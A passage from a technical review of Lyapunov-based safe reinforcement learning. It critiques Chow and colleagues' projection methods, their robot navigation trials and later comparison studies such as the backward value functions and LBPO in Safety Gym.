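With DDPG, the projections achieved higher return than the Lagrangian method on three tasks, while with PPO their advantage was in safety. Chow and colleagues do not claim both advantages for any single comparison in this list. Where the comparison is with "one of" the projections, the Lagrangian method is also being compared with the better of two algorithms.

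Point-Circle is the exception, and staying safe there means giving up a lot of return. On that task, the Lagrangian method either gained return by giving up safety or did about as well as the projections. Two of the three tasks where the projections did better are the Gather tasks, whose reward is unclear. HalfCheetah-Safe is therefore the clearest evidence for the projections, since its speed limit directly conflicts with its reward.

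The safety cost fell below the budget "quickly", which means that it was sometimes above the budget at first. Like the theory, the pseudocode requires a feasible initial policy, but Chow and colleagues do not describe how they obtained one for these tasks.

The results appear only as curves, with no table of final returns, safety costs or violations. This makes safety during training hard to judge. If the safety costs of ten runs are roughly normally distributed, with an average one standard deviation below the budget, we should still expect one or two runs to exceed it. Either a count of the updates at which each run was over budget or the total safety cost of training would have resolved this.

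Chow and colleagues found that a-projection often learned faster and violated the constraint less than θ-projection. We would expect the lower violation, because θ-projection enforces the Lyapunov condition only on average. The faster learning is more surprising. Chow and colleagues attributed it to less conservative updates and smoother gradients, but did not test these explanations separately.

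The DDPG versions tended to learn faster than the PPO versions on every task except Point-Circle, probably because DDPG reuses old data. The PPO versions controlled the safety cost better and could meet tighter budgets, which is consistent with the halved PPO budgets in the Gather tasks. The PPO runs were also longer, at about 100,000 episodes (20 million steps) on HalfCheetah-Safe, compared with 50,000 episodes for DDPG.

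### The stand-in for CPO

Chow and colleagues list CPO among their baselines, but none of the curves comes from the original algorithm. They used SPPO, their own PPO version of θ-projection, in its place, so SPPO is both a proposed method and a baseline.

They give three reasons for the substitute. It avoids the line search's computation, lets gradients pass through the whole algorithm, and makes the comparison with their other methods fairer, because those methods also let gradients through. The third reason is sound if the question is whether to project parameters or actions, because both versions then share the same underlying learner.

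But it does not show how either projection compares with CPO. Removing the line search probably makes the baseline less safe. The effect on return is harder to predict, because the line search shortens steps, which slows learning but may also prevent bad updates. SPPO may also have used the safety layer in its pseudocode, which CPO lacks.

Both a-projection and SPPO are Chow and colleagues' own algorithms. In 2019 they interpreted a-projection's better performance than SPPO as "more effective learning than CPO". They left that phrase out of the corresponding passage in the 2021 version, although they still state in the introduction that their algorithms outperform the baselines.

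### The tuned Lagrangian baseline

The Lagrangian method needs a starting value $\lambda_0$ for its multiplier. Without prior knowledge of the environment, Chow and colleagues chose it by grid search.

The tuning favored the baseline. An engineer who has to train safely on the first attempt cannot try several values and keep the best, so an untuned Lagrangian method would probably do worse than the curves show. The safety cost still oscillated after tuning, which strengthens the case against the method.

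However, tuning $\lambda_0$ doesn't stop the multiplier from lagging behind the policy. The convergence proof for the version Chow and colleagues describe even requires the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. A different update rule might have oscillated less, so the result applies to this form of the method, not to every use of a multiplier.

The curves also cannot show how sensitive the Lagrangian method is to $\lambda_0$, since they include only the best value. We would need curves for several starting values, along with a similar test of the projections' settings.

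### Changes in the peer-reviewed version

The paper first appeared as a preprint and at an ICML workshop in 2019. Chow and colleagues presented a revised version at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2020, and the proceedings came out in 2021.

Both versions use the same four tasks, with the same budgets and ten seeds. The main change is the mixing weight $\eta$ in the safety layer. Chow and colleagues do not report which values of $\eta$ they used or whether they repeated the experiments with the new layer, so we cannot tell how much the mixing contributed.

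They also narrowed one safety claim. In the 2019 caption to the PPO curves, they apparently claimed safe learning for both projections, although they printed "PPO" where they must have meant SPPO. In the 2021 caption, they claimed it only for a-projection. This weakens the evidence for θ-projection with PPO and agrees with the finding that a-projection had fewer violations. But the 2021 appendix still contains the older statement that the safe PPO algorithms did not exceed the budget on three of the tasks.

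The 2021 paper also describes its policies inconsistently. In the appendix, the policy networks learn both the mean and the variance, but a footnote in the main text says the variance is fixed.

### Navigation with lidar

The navigation problem comes from *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018). A robot without a map must reach a goal 5 to 10 metres away that it cannot see at the start, and stop within 30 centimetres of it.

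The robot observes 68 numbers. Sixty-four are distances from a lidar, a laser sensor that covers 220 degrees and has a range of 5 metres. The other four give the position of the goal relative to the robot and how fast that position is changing. The robot sets its forward speed and turning rate five times a second, and the simulator adds random noise to both observations and actions. A trip lasts at most 100 steps, or 20 seconds.

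The task cost at each step is the squared distance to the goal. The safety cost is

$$d=\frac{\text{speed}}{100}\ \text{ if an obstacle is within the impact radius, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Chow and colleagues call the total of the collision speeds the impact energy, although energy grows with the square of speed. Their measure counts hitting a wall at two metres per second as twice as bad as hitting it at one, but the energy is four times as large. In the 2021 version, they say they limit the total rather than the speed of each collision because the robot may brush lightly against a wall but should not ram it.

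They trained DDPG, its Lagrangian version and the two projections in a simulated space of 22 by 18 metres, with a budget of 100. The curves summarise 50 runs, and each evaluation used 100 trips from random starting points. A trip counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal before using up the budget.

By this measure, both projections did better than the other two methods. The unconstrained agent often got closer to its goal, but some of its runs failed because they exceeded the budget. The Lagrangian agents varied more from run to run. In the example routes, the Lagrangian agent zigzagged and collided more often, while the agent with a-projection took a safer path.

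Chow and colleagues then moved the trained agents to a simulated office floor of 60 by 47 metres, about seven times the area of the training floor, with goals up to 15 metres away. All four methods succeeded less often as the distance grew, but the projections kept higher success rates and lower safety costs than the other methods. If the 20-second limit also applied here, some of the decline came from the longer trips.

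### Why every method exceeded the budget

Chow and colleagues report that all four methods, including both projections, exceeded the navigation budget on average, settling at a safety cost above 100. This is consistent with the successes on individual trips, because a few trips with very high costs can raise the average above the limit.

They blame errors in the learned functions, the randomness of the problem and a budget that was too strict. In 2019 they added that satisfying a constraint in a real problem usually takes much more training data than achieving a high return.

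The explanation that the budget was too strict is hard to accept. A robot that stands still has a safety cost of zero, except when noise moves it slightly near an obstacle, so feasible policies exist for almost any budget. A strict budget could make the goal impossible to reach, but a method that enforces the constraint should then produce a policy that makes less progress towards the goal rather than one that exceeds the limit.

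The budget does not look strict either. Fetch's top speed is 7 kilometres an hour, or 1.9 metres per second. Because the formula divides by 100, a robot that collided at top speed on every step would have a total safety cost of only 1.9, far below the budget. Without the division, the budget would allow collisions at top speed for half the trip. The formula and the budget don't match as published, but the paper does not state its units, and its measure of speed may include how fast the direction of the goal changes, so the true scale could be different.

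Errors in the learned functions are a more convincing explanation, and they are likely in this task. The observation leaves out obstacles behind the robot and the number of steps left, so the safety critic must give the same observation the same value at the start of a trip as in its last second. Chiang and colleagues accordingly treat the same task as a partially observable process, in which the agent sees only part of the state, while the Lyapunov argument assumes that it sees all of it.

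The auxiliary cost may also cause trouble. The navigation problem has no discounting, and the formula for the constant auxiliary cost gives zero when $\gamma=1$. The algorithm must have used a discount factor anyway or divided the unused budget by the number of steps, but Chow and colleagues do not specify which.

The navigation results therefore support the claim that the projections had fewer costly collisions than the other two methods, but they do not show that the projections can enforce a budget in a noisy, partly observed problem.

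### The Fetch trial

Finally, Chow and colleagues ran the DDPG policy with a-projection on a real Fetch robot in an office. Fetch weighs 150 kilograms, so a collision at top speed would be serious. The robot repeated 12 navigation tasks five times and travelled 500 metres in total, through narrow corridors and past people walking.

Chow and colleagues report that the robot robustly avoided both fixed obstacles and people. Unlike in simulation, it wobbled, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor. Several times, when it found no clear path, it stayed where it was instead of squeezing past an obstacle. They say this is exactly the behaviour they wanted from the Lyapunov method.

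The trial shows that a policy trained in simulation can work on a real robot, despite wheel slip and moving people that its training did not include. This is useful because many learned controllers fail at this step. But Fetch ran only the finished policy, so the trial does not test whether the method keeps a physical robot safe while it learns. The policy also came from a simulation study in which every method exceeded its budget.

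The trial also cannot show that the Lyapunov constraint caused the robot's cautious behaviour, because no other policy drove the same robot through the same tasks. An unconstrained policy might also have stopped in front of a blocked path. Chiang and colleagues had already run Fetch without a safety budget, using a reward that included terms for collisions and distance to obstacles. They observed that it reliably avoided moving obstacles and travelled paths of more than 80 metres without colliding. People in a corridor also tend to step aside for a heavy robot, whatever policy it follows.

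The trial was also small. Even if none of the 60 trips involved a collision, a true collision rate of one in twenty would still be plausible, and repeating the same 12 tasks gives less information than 60 different ones. Chow and colleagues give no collision count, success rate or measured safety cost for the robot. It may not have finished every trip, since 60 trips to goals about 10 metres away should total at least 600 metres, not 500, though rounding may explain the difference.

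A more informative trial would have run the unconstrained and Lagrangian policies on the same 12 tasks, in random order, and recorded the speed of every collision. Soft obstacles could have replaced people to avoid putting anyone at risk.

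## Later constructions and comparisons by other researchers

Most of the evidence so far comes from Chow and colleagues' tests of their own method. Other researchers have since changed the per-state constraint, how an update enforces it, or the quantity it limits, and some tested the original method alongside their own.

### Counting the cost already incurred

The Lyapunov condition at a state concerns only the present step and the future. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) also counts the safety cost the agent has probably incurred by the time it reaches that state. Its constraint compares past and future cost directly with the budget, so it needs no auxiliary cost.

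The past cost comes from a backward value function, $B_\pi(x)$, which is the expected safety cost from the start of the trip through the present step, given that the agent is now in state $x$. Suppose a robot reaches a doorway by a clear corridor on three trips out of four and by a route with two obstacles on the rest. If the doorway itself adds no cost, its backward value is $0.25\times2=0.5$.

To compute $B_\pi$ in general, we need the probability of each previous state. Bayes' rule gives

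$$\overleftarrow P_\pi(x'|x)=\frac{\nu_\pi(x')\sum_a\pi(a|x')P(x|x',a)}{\nu_\pi(x)},$$

where $\nu_\pi(x)$ is the long-run share of time that the agent spends in $x$. The backward value function then satisfies a Bellman equation that runs towards the start state:

$$B_\pi(x)=d(x)+\sum_{x'}\overleftarrow P_\pi(x'|x)\,B_\pi(x'),\qquad B_\pi(x_0)=d(x_0).$$

A critic can learn this function from ordinary trajectories by moving its estimate at each state towards the safety cost there plus its estimate at the previous state.

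The constraint follows by splitting a trip at the present step. The cost of the whole trip is the cost up to and including this step, plus the cost from this step onwards, minus the cost of the step itself, which we have counted twice. Given that the agent is in $x$, the expected total is therefore $B_\pi(x)+D_\pi(x)-d(x)$. To turn this into a limit on the next policy, Satija and colleagues keep the current policy's estimates and change only the action probabilities at $x$:

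$$\sum_a\pi(a|x)\,Q_D(x,a)+B_{\pi_k}(x)-d(x)\;\le\;d_0\quad\text{for every }x.$$

This is again one linear constraint per state, and the update picks the action probabilities with the lowest task cost that satisfy it.

The derivation assumes a finite horizon of $T$ steps and an ergodic process. Under every policy, the agent must be able to reach every state from any other, and it must not cycle through the states with a fixed period. Ergodicity ensures that the shares $\nu_\pi$ exist and are positive, but it is a strong assumption for a policy that avoids part of the map. If the robot never turns left at a fork, the states on the left have a share of zero, and Bayes' rule divides by zero there. Satija and colleagues acknowledge a gap between this assumption and the algorithms they ran.

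### Why successive policies must be close

The two-step example from the discussion of auxiliary costs shows what can go wrong with this constraint. The agent passes through state A and then state B, the risky action has a safety cost of 1 in either, the budget is 1 and the baseline always takes the safe action. (Since the cost depends on the action here, the term $B_{\pi_k}(x)-d(x)$ stands for the cost of the steps before $x$.)

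The constraint permits the risky action at A because there is no past cost and the baseline will incur none at B. It also permits the risky action at B because the baseline has incurred no cost at A. The new policy therefore takes the risky action at both, and its safety cost is 2, twice the budget. At the next update, the expected past cost at B and the expected future cost at A are both 1, so the constraint permits only the safe action at each. The safety cost then alternates between 0 and 2.

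Under the constraint, each state can use the whole unused budget, even if other states use it too. The Lyapunov method prevents this by dividing the budget between states in advance, so that $\varepsilon(A)+\varepsilon(B)$ is at most 1.

Satija and colleagues prevent such jumps with a limit on the total variation distance between successive policies at every state:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{k+1},\pi_k)(x)\;\le\;\frac{d_0-D_{\pi_k}(x_0)}{2D_{\max}T^2}.$$

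In the two-step example, the limit is one eighth. On their own test grid, where a pit costs 10, the budget is 20 and a trip lasts up to 200 steps, the limit is at most 0.000025, or one changed decision in 40,000.

The right-hand side is the same as the first limit in Chow and colleagues' closeness assumption. Satija and colleagues argue that their version is more useful because it compares two successive policies, whereas the earlier one compares the baseline with an unknown optimal policy. An algorithm can enforce the new limit, but Chow and colleagues need closeness only to show that their method can find the optimal policy. SPI keeps every policy feasible without it, so the backward method relies on a stronger assumption for safety.

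The feasibility proof in Satija and colleagues' appendix does not use the per-state constraint either. If two policies differ by at most $\sigma$ at every state, the expected future cost changes by at most $2\sigma D_{\max}T$ per step and $2\sigma D_{\max}T^2$ per trip. The limit on $\sigma$ keeps this change within the unused budget, so any update that small is feasible, even one that ignores past costs. A second result in the appendix permits larger steps, but only if the current policy is feasible from every state.

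The backward constraint can also be too strict. The robot that chooses by coin flip between a route with two obstacle touches and one with eight meets its budget of 5 on average. But once it is on the eight-touch route, its past and future touches add up to eight whatever it does, so no action there satisfies the constraint. This happens because the constraint applies the budget to the average over trips that pass through each state, rather than the average over all trips.

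The proof that the return never falls assumes that the old policy is among the candidates for the update, as in SPI. But a policy can be feasible from the start state and still violate the backward constraint elsewhere, as the coin-flipping robot's does. Satija and colleagues note that their constraint is generally stricter than the budget and leave open how much this lowers the return.

### Tests of the backward method

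Satija and colleagues first compared their backward method with the Lyapunov method on a 12 by 12 grid with pits in 30 per cent of the cells. The budget allowed two pits per trip on average. Over 20 random seeds, the backward method kept to the budget better than the Lyapunov method but had a somewhat lower return. Training started from a random policy, and even the backward method exceeded the budget at first.

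They then used three of the simulated control tasks from the previous section: the running robot with a speed limit, Point-Gather and Point-Circle. The budgets were 50, 4 and 10 respectively; Chow and colleagues had used a tighter budget of 7 for Point-Circle. They ran each method with ten seeds on PPO and on A2C (advantage actor-critic), a simpler on-policy algorithm. The backward method stayed within the budget for most of training and did so more reliably than the Lyapunov method, especially with A2C. In Point-Circle with PPO, it exceeded the budget. Some runs ended with a good, feasible policy, but others went over the budget and never recovered.

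The stricter constraint may explain both the better safety and the lower return on the grid. But the tested algorithms differ from the one in the theorem. They discount future costs, and their pseudocode includes a safeguard update but no limit on the distance between policies. For continuous actions, they use a safety layer like a-projection's, with the backward value in the constraint.

Satija and colleagues report their results only as smoothed curves with 80 per cent confidence intervals, so a short violation in a few runs could be invisible. They also tried each algorithm with and without the safeguard, under both the full budget and one 20 per cent tighter, and kept each algorithm's best setting.

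### A barrier in place of a projection

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, keep Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov constraint and change how the update enforces it. Their method, LBPO, adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective, a penalty that grows without limit as the policy approaches the edge of the constraint. With a constant auxiliary cost, the constraint for a deterministic policy is $Q_D(x,\pi(x))-Q_D(x,\pi_B(x))\le\varepsilon$, and the penalty at state $x$ is

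$$\psi(x)=-\beta\log\Big(\varepsilon-\big[Q_D(x,\pi(x))-Q_D(x,\pi_B(x))\big]\Big).$$

The number $\beta$ controls how cautious the agent is. When the new action is as safe as the baseline's, the bracket is zero. As the increase in safety cost approaches $\varepsilon$, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the penalty to plus infinity.

The agent never computes the steep part of this curve when it chooses a direction, because LBPO takes the gradient at the baseline policy, where the bracket is zero. There, the gradient of the whole objective is

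$$\nabla Q_c+\frac{\beta}{\varepsilon}\nabla Q_D,\qquad \frac{\beta}{\varepsilon}=\frac{\beta}{(1-\gamma)\,(d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0))}.$$

This has the same form as a step of the Lagrangian method, with $\beta/\varepsilon$ as the multiplier, but LBPO computes the multiplier from the unused budget rather than raising it only after violations. With $\beta=0.005$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier is 0.05 when ten units of budget remain, 0.5 when one remains and 5 when a tenth of a unit remains. Like CPO, LBPO then limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. A line search shortens the step until it also satisfies the Lyapunov constraint.

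The formula suggests that LBPO will leave part of the safety budget unused. The agent stops accepting more safety cost when one more unit would raise the task return by $\beta/\varepsilon$. If that unit would raise the return by 0.05, the agent leaves ten units of the budget unused. A larger $\beta$ leaves a wider margin, which agrees with Sikchi and colleagues' finding that it makes the agent more cautious.

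The barrier stops working when the policy is already over budget. Then $\varepsilon$ is negative, so the logarithm at the baseline is undefined and the formula $\beta/\varepsilon$ has the wrong sign. A program that used this formula would make the policy less safe. Sikchi and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ is positive, and their pseudocode has no recovery step. Some of their policies exceeded the budget, so their program must have had a rule for this case, which the paper omits.

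### Results in Safety Gym

Sikchi and colleagues tested LBPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI. A robot (a point, a car or a four-legged machine called Doggo) has to reach a series of goals or push a box to them, at two levels of difficulty. The obstacles include hazard areas, vases and pillars. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the constraint budget was 25. Each result is the average of three random seeds trained for 20 million steps.

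The comparison included PPO without a constraint, a Lagrangian version of PPO, CPO, and SDDPG with a-projection. It also included BACKTRACK, a simple rule that Sikchi and colleagues designed. BACKTRACK optimizes only for the task while the current policy is within the constraint budget, and only for safety when the policy exceeds it. It uses the same trust region as LBPO.

In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of training policies that exceeded the budget, and the second is the final return as a percentage of unconstrained PPO's. The last row shows the average over the eight tasks.

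| Task | Lagrangian PPO | CPO | SDDPG-a | BACKTRACK | LBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 48 / 83 | 79 / 45 | 78 / 45 | 85 / 67 | 4 / 48 |
| PointGoal2 | 60 / 20 | 75 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 94 / 5 | 34 / 3 |
| PointPush1 | 51 / 66 | 14 / 38 | 12 / 59 | 19 / 53 | 0 / 68 |
| PointPush2 | 51 / 48 | 66 / 21 | 36 / 22 | 77 / 41 | 0 / 36 |
| CarGoal1 | 56 / 45 | 89 / 8 | 54 / 10 | 79 / 50 | 3 / 38 |
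| CarGoal2 | 61 / 7 | 57 / 17 | 68 / 21 | 84 / 16 | 0 / 21 |
| CarPush1 | 39 / 70 | 10 / 0 | 26 / 43 | 23 / 87 | 1 / 49 |
| CarPush2 | 58 / 35 | 49 / 40 | 23 / 37 | 79 / 40 | 3 / 43 |
| Average | 53 / 47 | 55 / 21 | 49 / 30 | 68 / 45 | 6 / 38 |

The table omits the four Doggo tasks because no constrained method reached more than 8 per cent of PPO's return on them. CPO, SDDPG-a and LBPO never exceeded the budget on these tasks, but this is weak evidence of safety because their returns were so low.

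SDDPG-a did much worse in this comparison than in Chow and colleagues' experiments. About half its policies exceeded the budget, only slightly fewer than with the Lagrangian method, and its average return was lower. It violated the constraint less often than the Lagrangian method on five of the eight tasks and more often on the other three. All the constrained methods started from the same pretrained policy, so a worse starting policy cannot explain the difference.

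LBPO had far fewer violations than SDDPG-a on every task in the table and a higher return on all but CarGoal2, where the two were almost equal. On average, though, 6 per cent of its policies still broke the limit. LBPO updated its policy after every 30 trips, or about 670 times in all, so about 37 infeasible policies per task each ran for 30 trips.

Sikchi and colleagues found no safe policy for PointGoal2, even when they trained on the safety cost alone. The Lyapunov guarantee requires a feasible baseline, so it does not apply here, and LBPO exceeded the budget in a third of its updates.

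The percentage of infeasible policies is a harsh measure for a method that uses its whole safety budget. If the true safety cost settles exactly at the limit, random variation puts about half the measured values above it, even if only slightly. A rate near 50 per cent could therefore mean small or large excesses. LBPO settles below the limit by design, and this margin probably explains some of its advantage. Chow and colleagues had suggested using a tighter budget as a precaution, but Sikchi and colleagues did not do this for the other methods. An SDDPG that aimed for 20 instead of 25 would have been a fairer comparison.

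Tuning also favours LBPO. Sikchi and colleagues tried four values of its parameter $\beta$ and used 0.005 for most tasks, but 0.008 or 0.01 for three. They describe no similar search for SDDPG.

### Sensitivity to critic errors

Sikchi and colleagues also argue that LBPO tolerates errors in the safety critic better. They tested this on a small problem in which an agent starts at the origin of a plane and moves for ten steps. At each step, its reward and its safety cost both equal its distance from the origin, and the safety budget is 2. They reduced the number of samples used to estimate the critic and counted violations over 100 rounds of training, averaged over five seeds. With fewer samples, violations rose quickly for CPO and SDDPG but much less for LBPO.

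In this problem, reward and safety cost are equal, so a higher return always uses more budget and the best feasible policy lies exactly at the limit. This is a severe test for CPO and SDDPG, which use as much of the budget as they can. The result shows that LBPO's margin absorbs errors, but it doesn't show that the barrier does this better than a tighter budget would.

### How much the recovery step explains

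CPO and SDDPG both switch to reducing the safety cost when a policy exceeds the budget. Sikchi and colleagues suspected that this recovery step, rather than the constrained update, accounted for most of the two methods' safety. They tested this with BACKTRACK, whose only safety mechanism is the recovery step. It was competitive with both methods on safety and return, and they concluded that recovery was enough to explain the performance of CPO and SDDPG. Both methods also used the recovery step often during the first 400 updates, in many cases about as often as BACKTRACK.

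The table supports only part of this conclusion. BACKTRACK had a higher return than SDDPG-a on six of the eight tasks, but also more violations on six of them. On CarPush2, BACKTRACK's return was 40 per cent of PPO's and SDDPG-a's was 37 per cent, but 79 per cent of BACKTRACK's policies were over budget, compared with 23 per cent of SDDPG-a's. CPO had fewer violations than BACKTRACK on seven tasks. The constrained updates therefore did prevent some violations, but they also lowered return.

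BACKTRACK is still an important baseline. A method with a safeguard can look safe in a plot of average cost because it keeps returning to the limit after crossing it. Chow and colleagues did not report results for the safeguard alone, so readers cannot separate its effect from the projection's in their curves.

### Predicting violations from uncertain estimates

The method in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* adds a second safety mechanism to safe DQN. A group of neural networks predicts the probability that a sequence of actions will violate the constraint. Each network trains on a different random sample of the data (bootstrapping), and random units switch off during prediction (dropout). The spread of the predictions then gives a measure of uncertainty. The agent chooses the action sequence with the lowest value of

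$$\lambda_e\,\mathbb E[P_{CV}]+\lambda_v\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(P_{CV})},$$

where $P_{CV}$ is the predicted probability of a violation and the weights $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_v$ are settings.

A positive $\lambda_v$ makes the agent avoid uncertain actions, but the paper gives $\lambda_v=-2000$. If the sign is correct, the uncertainty term makes uncertain actions more attractive. The paper presents this as a way to allow more exploration, arguing that safe DQN already guarantees safety, but that guarantee requires accurate critics and a feasible baseline.

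Safe DQN still computes the auxiliary cost and $Q_L$ from single estimates of the safety cost and the remaining trip length, so the uncertainty estimates do not enter the Lyapunov constraint either. The prediction networks may steer the agent away from some bad actions, but they do not correct errors in these single estimates. An algorithm could correct for those errors by using a pessimistic estimate, such as the average of several safety critics plus a multiple of their spread.

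Besides the grid with fixed obstacles described earlier, the paper used a 16 by 16 grid with eight moving obstacles. The agent saw only a window of 5 by 8 cells, and the limit was 10 collisions. Safe DQN again became safe only at the end, and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO never did.

The new method also has the advantage of a Transformer, a neural network that can weigh information from earlier in a sequence, so the agent can remember obstacles it no longer sees. The paper attributes much of the improvement to this memory. It does not test the Transformer and the violation predictor separately, so we cannot tell how much the uncertainty estimates contribute.

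The Lagrangian baselines also look weak. On the fixed grid, TRPO with a multiplier found no feasible policy even at low obstacle densities. With few obstacles, a direct route stays within a budget of 5, so the failure suggests a problem with training, not the constraint. The paper presents the results as curves and does not give the number of seeds.

### Finding the states from which an agent can stay safe

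Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, use the Lyapunov condition to find, without knowing the dynamics, the states from which a robot can avoid an unsafe region with at least a given probability. Their problem has no separate task cost. The safety cost uses the extra bit of memory described in the first section, so its expected total $V_\pi(x)$ is the probability of ever entering the region.

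Chow and colleagues limit the safety cost from one start state. Huh and Yang limit it from every state in a set $S_0$, usually all states from which the current policy's risk is at most a tolerance $\alpha$. Their auxiliary cost is therefore

$$\varepsilon=\min_{x\in S_0}\frac{\alpha-V_{\pi_k}(x)}{T_{\pi_k}(x)},$$

where $T_{\pi_k}(x)$ is the expected time until the agent enters the unsafe region or the trip ends. Then $L(x)$ is at most $V_{\pi_k}(x)+\varepsilon\,T_{\pi_k}(x)\le\alpha$ for every state in the set. Any induced policy keeps all these states within the tolerance, and the set of safe states can only grow.

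The minimum makes this auxiliary cost very small in practice. If the risk from even one state in the set is exactly $\alpha$, then $\varepsilon$ is zero for every state in the set. In a continuous space, the risk at the edge of the safe set usually equals $\alpha$, so the formula would leave no slack. Huh and Yang's deep-learning version instead estimates the remaining slack from states on the latest 100 trajectories.

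The Lyapunov condition is hardly necessary for the policy that defines the safe set. Ordinary policy iteration that minimizes only the violation probability never raises that probability from any state, so the safe set already grows without the condition. The condition can even rule out safer actions, because $Q_L$ includes the remaining time. With $\varepsilon=0.005$, an action that lowers the risk by 0.05 but lengthens the trip by 20 steps raises $Q_L$ by 0.05, ten times the allowance. Huh and Yang observed that the constraint term reduced the overall performance of this version in their deep-learning test.

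The condition is more useful for exploration. A learner that knows little about a state should assume it is unsafe, but a safe policy then never visits that state, so the learner never corrects the assumption. Huh and Yang therefore train a second policy that takes as much risk as the Lyapunov condition permits. In their example, an agent in a row of five cells knows that the three on the left are safe. At the edge of this area, it steps into the unknown cell with probability 0.1, and if it often returns safely, the new cell joins the safe set. The 0.1 limit applies to the whole trip. An agent that took this chance on two visits to the edge would enter the unknown cell with probability 0.19, and the Lyapunov condition limits this total risk by accounting for later visits.

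Huh and Yang tested both versions with a tolerance of 0.2. The first problem was a double integrator, a system in which the agent controls acceleration. A table stored the values, and each run had 100 policy updates with a million steps before each. Over 20 seeds, the exploring version identified 44 per cent of the safe states, against 34 per cent for ordinary Q-learning.

The second problem was Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, tested using ten seeds and networks trained by DDPG. Labelling an unsafe state as safe is the more serious error here. The version with exploration did this for 4.1 per cent of all states, the version without exploration for 5.2 per cent and the ordinary algorithm for 7.3 per cent. The best run with exploration identified 77.7 per cent of the safe states, but results varied widely between seeds. Sometimes the exploring policy became almost the same as the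 safe one, which would happen if $\varepsilon$ shrank towards zero.

In the Reacher tests, the agent also switched to the safer policy when fewer than 80 per cent of the latest 100 episodes were safe. This fallback makes sense for a robot, but it means that the measured safety of exploration does not come from the Lyapunov condition alone. Huh and Yang's baseline was the same learner without the constraint, so their results do not show how the method compares with Chow and colleagues' algorithms.

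### How closely these tests repeat the original

The studies used different tasks, budgets and versions of the Lyapunov method.

| Study | Tasks | Seeds | Budget | Lyapunov method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satija and colleagues | Grid; three control tasks | 20; 10 | 20; 4, 50 and 10 | Versions for the grid, A2C and PPO |
| Sikchi and colleagues | 12 Safety Gym tasks | 3 | 25 | Their own version of SDDPG-a |
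| *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* | Grids with fixed or moving obstacles | Not given | 1 and 5; 10 | Safe DQN |
| Huh and Yang | Double integrator; Reacher | 20; 10 | Probability of 0.2 | None |

Sikchi and colleagues wrote their own version of SDDPG because the original code was unavailable. Satija and colleagues do not say where their Lyapunov baseline came from, but at least the A2C version must be new, because Chow and colleagues had tested only DDPG and PPO on the control tasks. Poor results for these baselines may therefore come from the method or from details that the original papers did not specify.

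To implement a-projection's chain of safety layers without storing every earlier policy, Sikchi and colleagues trained a new network to imitate each corrected policy. They report that imitation errors led to frequent violations. Chow and colleagues' pseudocode for a-projection contains no imitation step, so the high violation rate in Safety Gym may partly result from this addition.

The Safety Gym version also seems to lack the mixing with the baseline action that Chow and colleagues added in 2021, because Sikchi and colleagues describe no mixing and cite only the 2018 and 2019 papers. Satija and colleagues tried a similar mixture in their own safety layer, on Point-Gather and the running robot. The returns changed somewhat, but the pattern of constraint satisfaction stayed the same.

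LBPO would be difficult to reproduce from the paper. According to the paper, the program ignores the barrier when $\beta$ is below 0.05, but every value of $\beta$ in the experiments is below 0.05, so the barrier would never apply. Perhaps the threshold refers to the multiplier $\beta/\varepsilon$. The theory also uses a discounted safety cost, while the reported costs and the limit of 25 are undiscounted totals over 1,000 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 25 spread evenly over those steps has a discounted total of only 2.5. The paper does not explain how the program converted one into the other.

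According to Kushwaha and Biron, the open problem for Lyapunov methods in general is whether certificates remain valid under function approximation and distribution shift. In CMDPs, the certificate is the learned safety value function, and the critic errors and covariate shift described earlier can make it invalid. LBPO leaves a margin for both, but Sikchi and colleagues do not show how large it must be.

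According to Kushwaha and Biron, the most active area since 2022 has been combining Lyapunov functions with control barrier functions. Despite the similar name, control barrier functions differ from LBPO's logarithmic barrier penalty. A control barrier function describes a set of safe states, and the controller must choose actions that keep the system inside it. These methods aim for pointwise safety, so their success would not show that an agent can keep an expected total cost within a budget.
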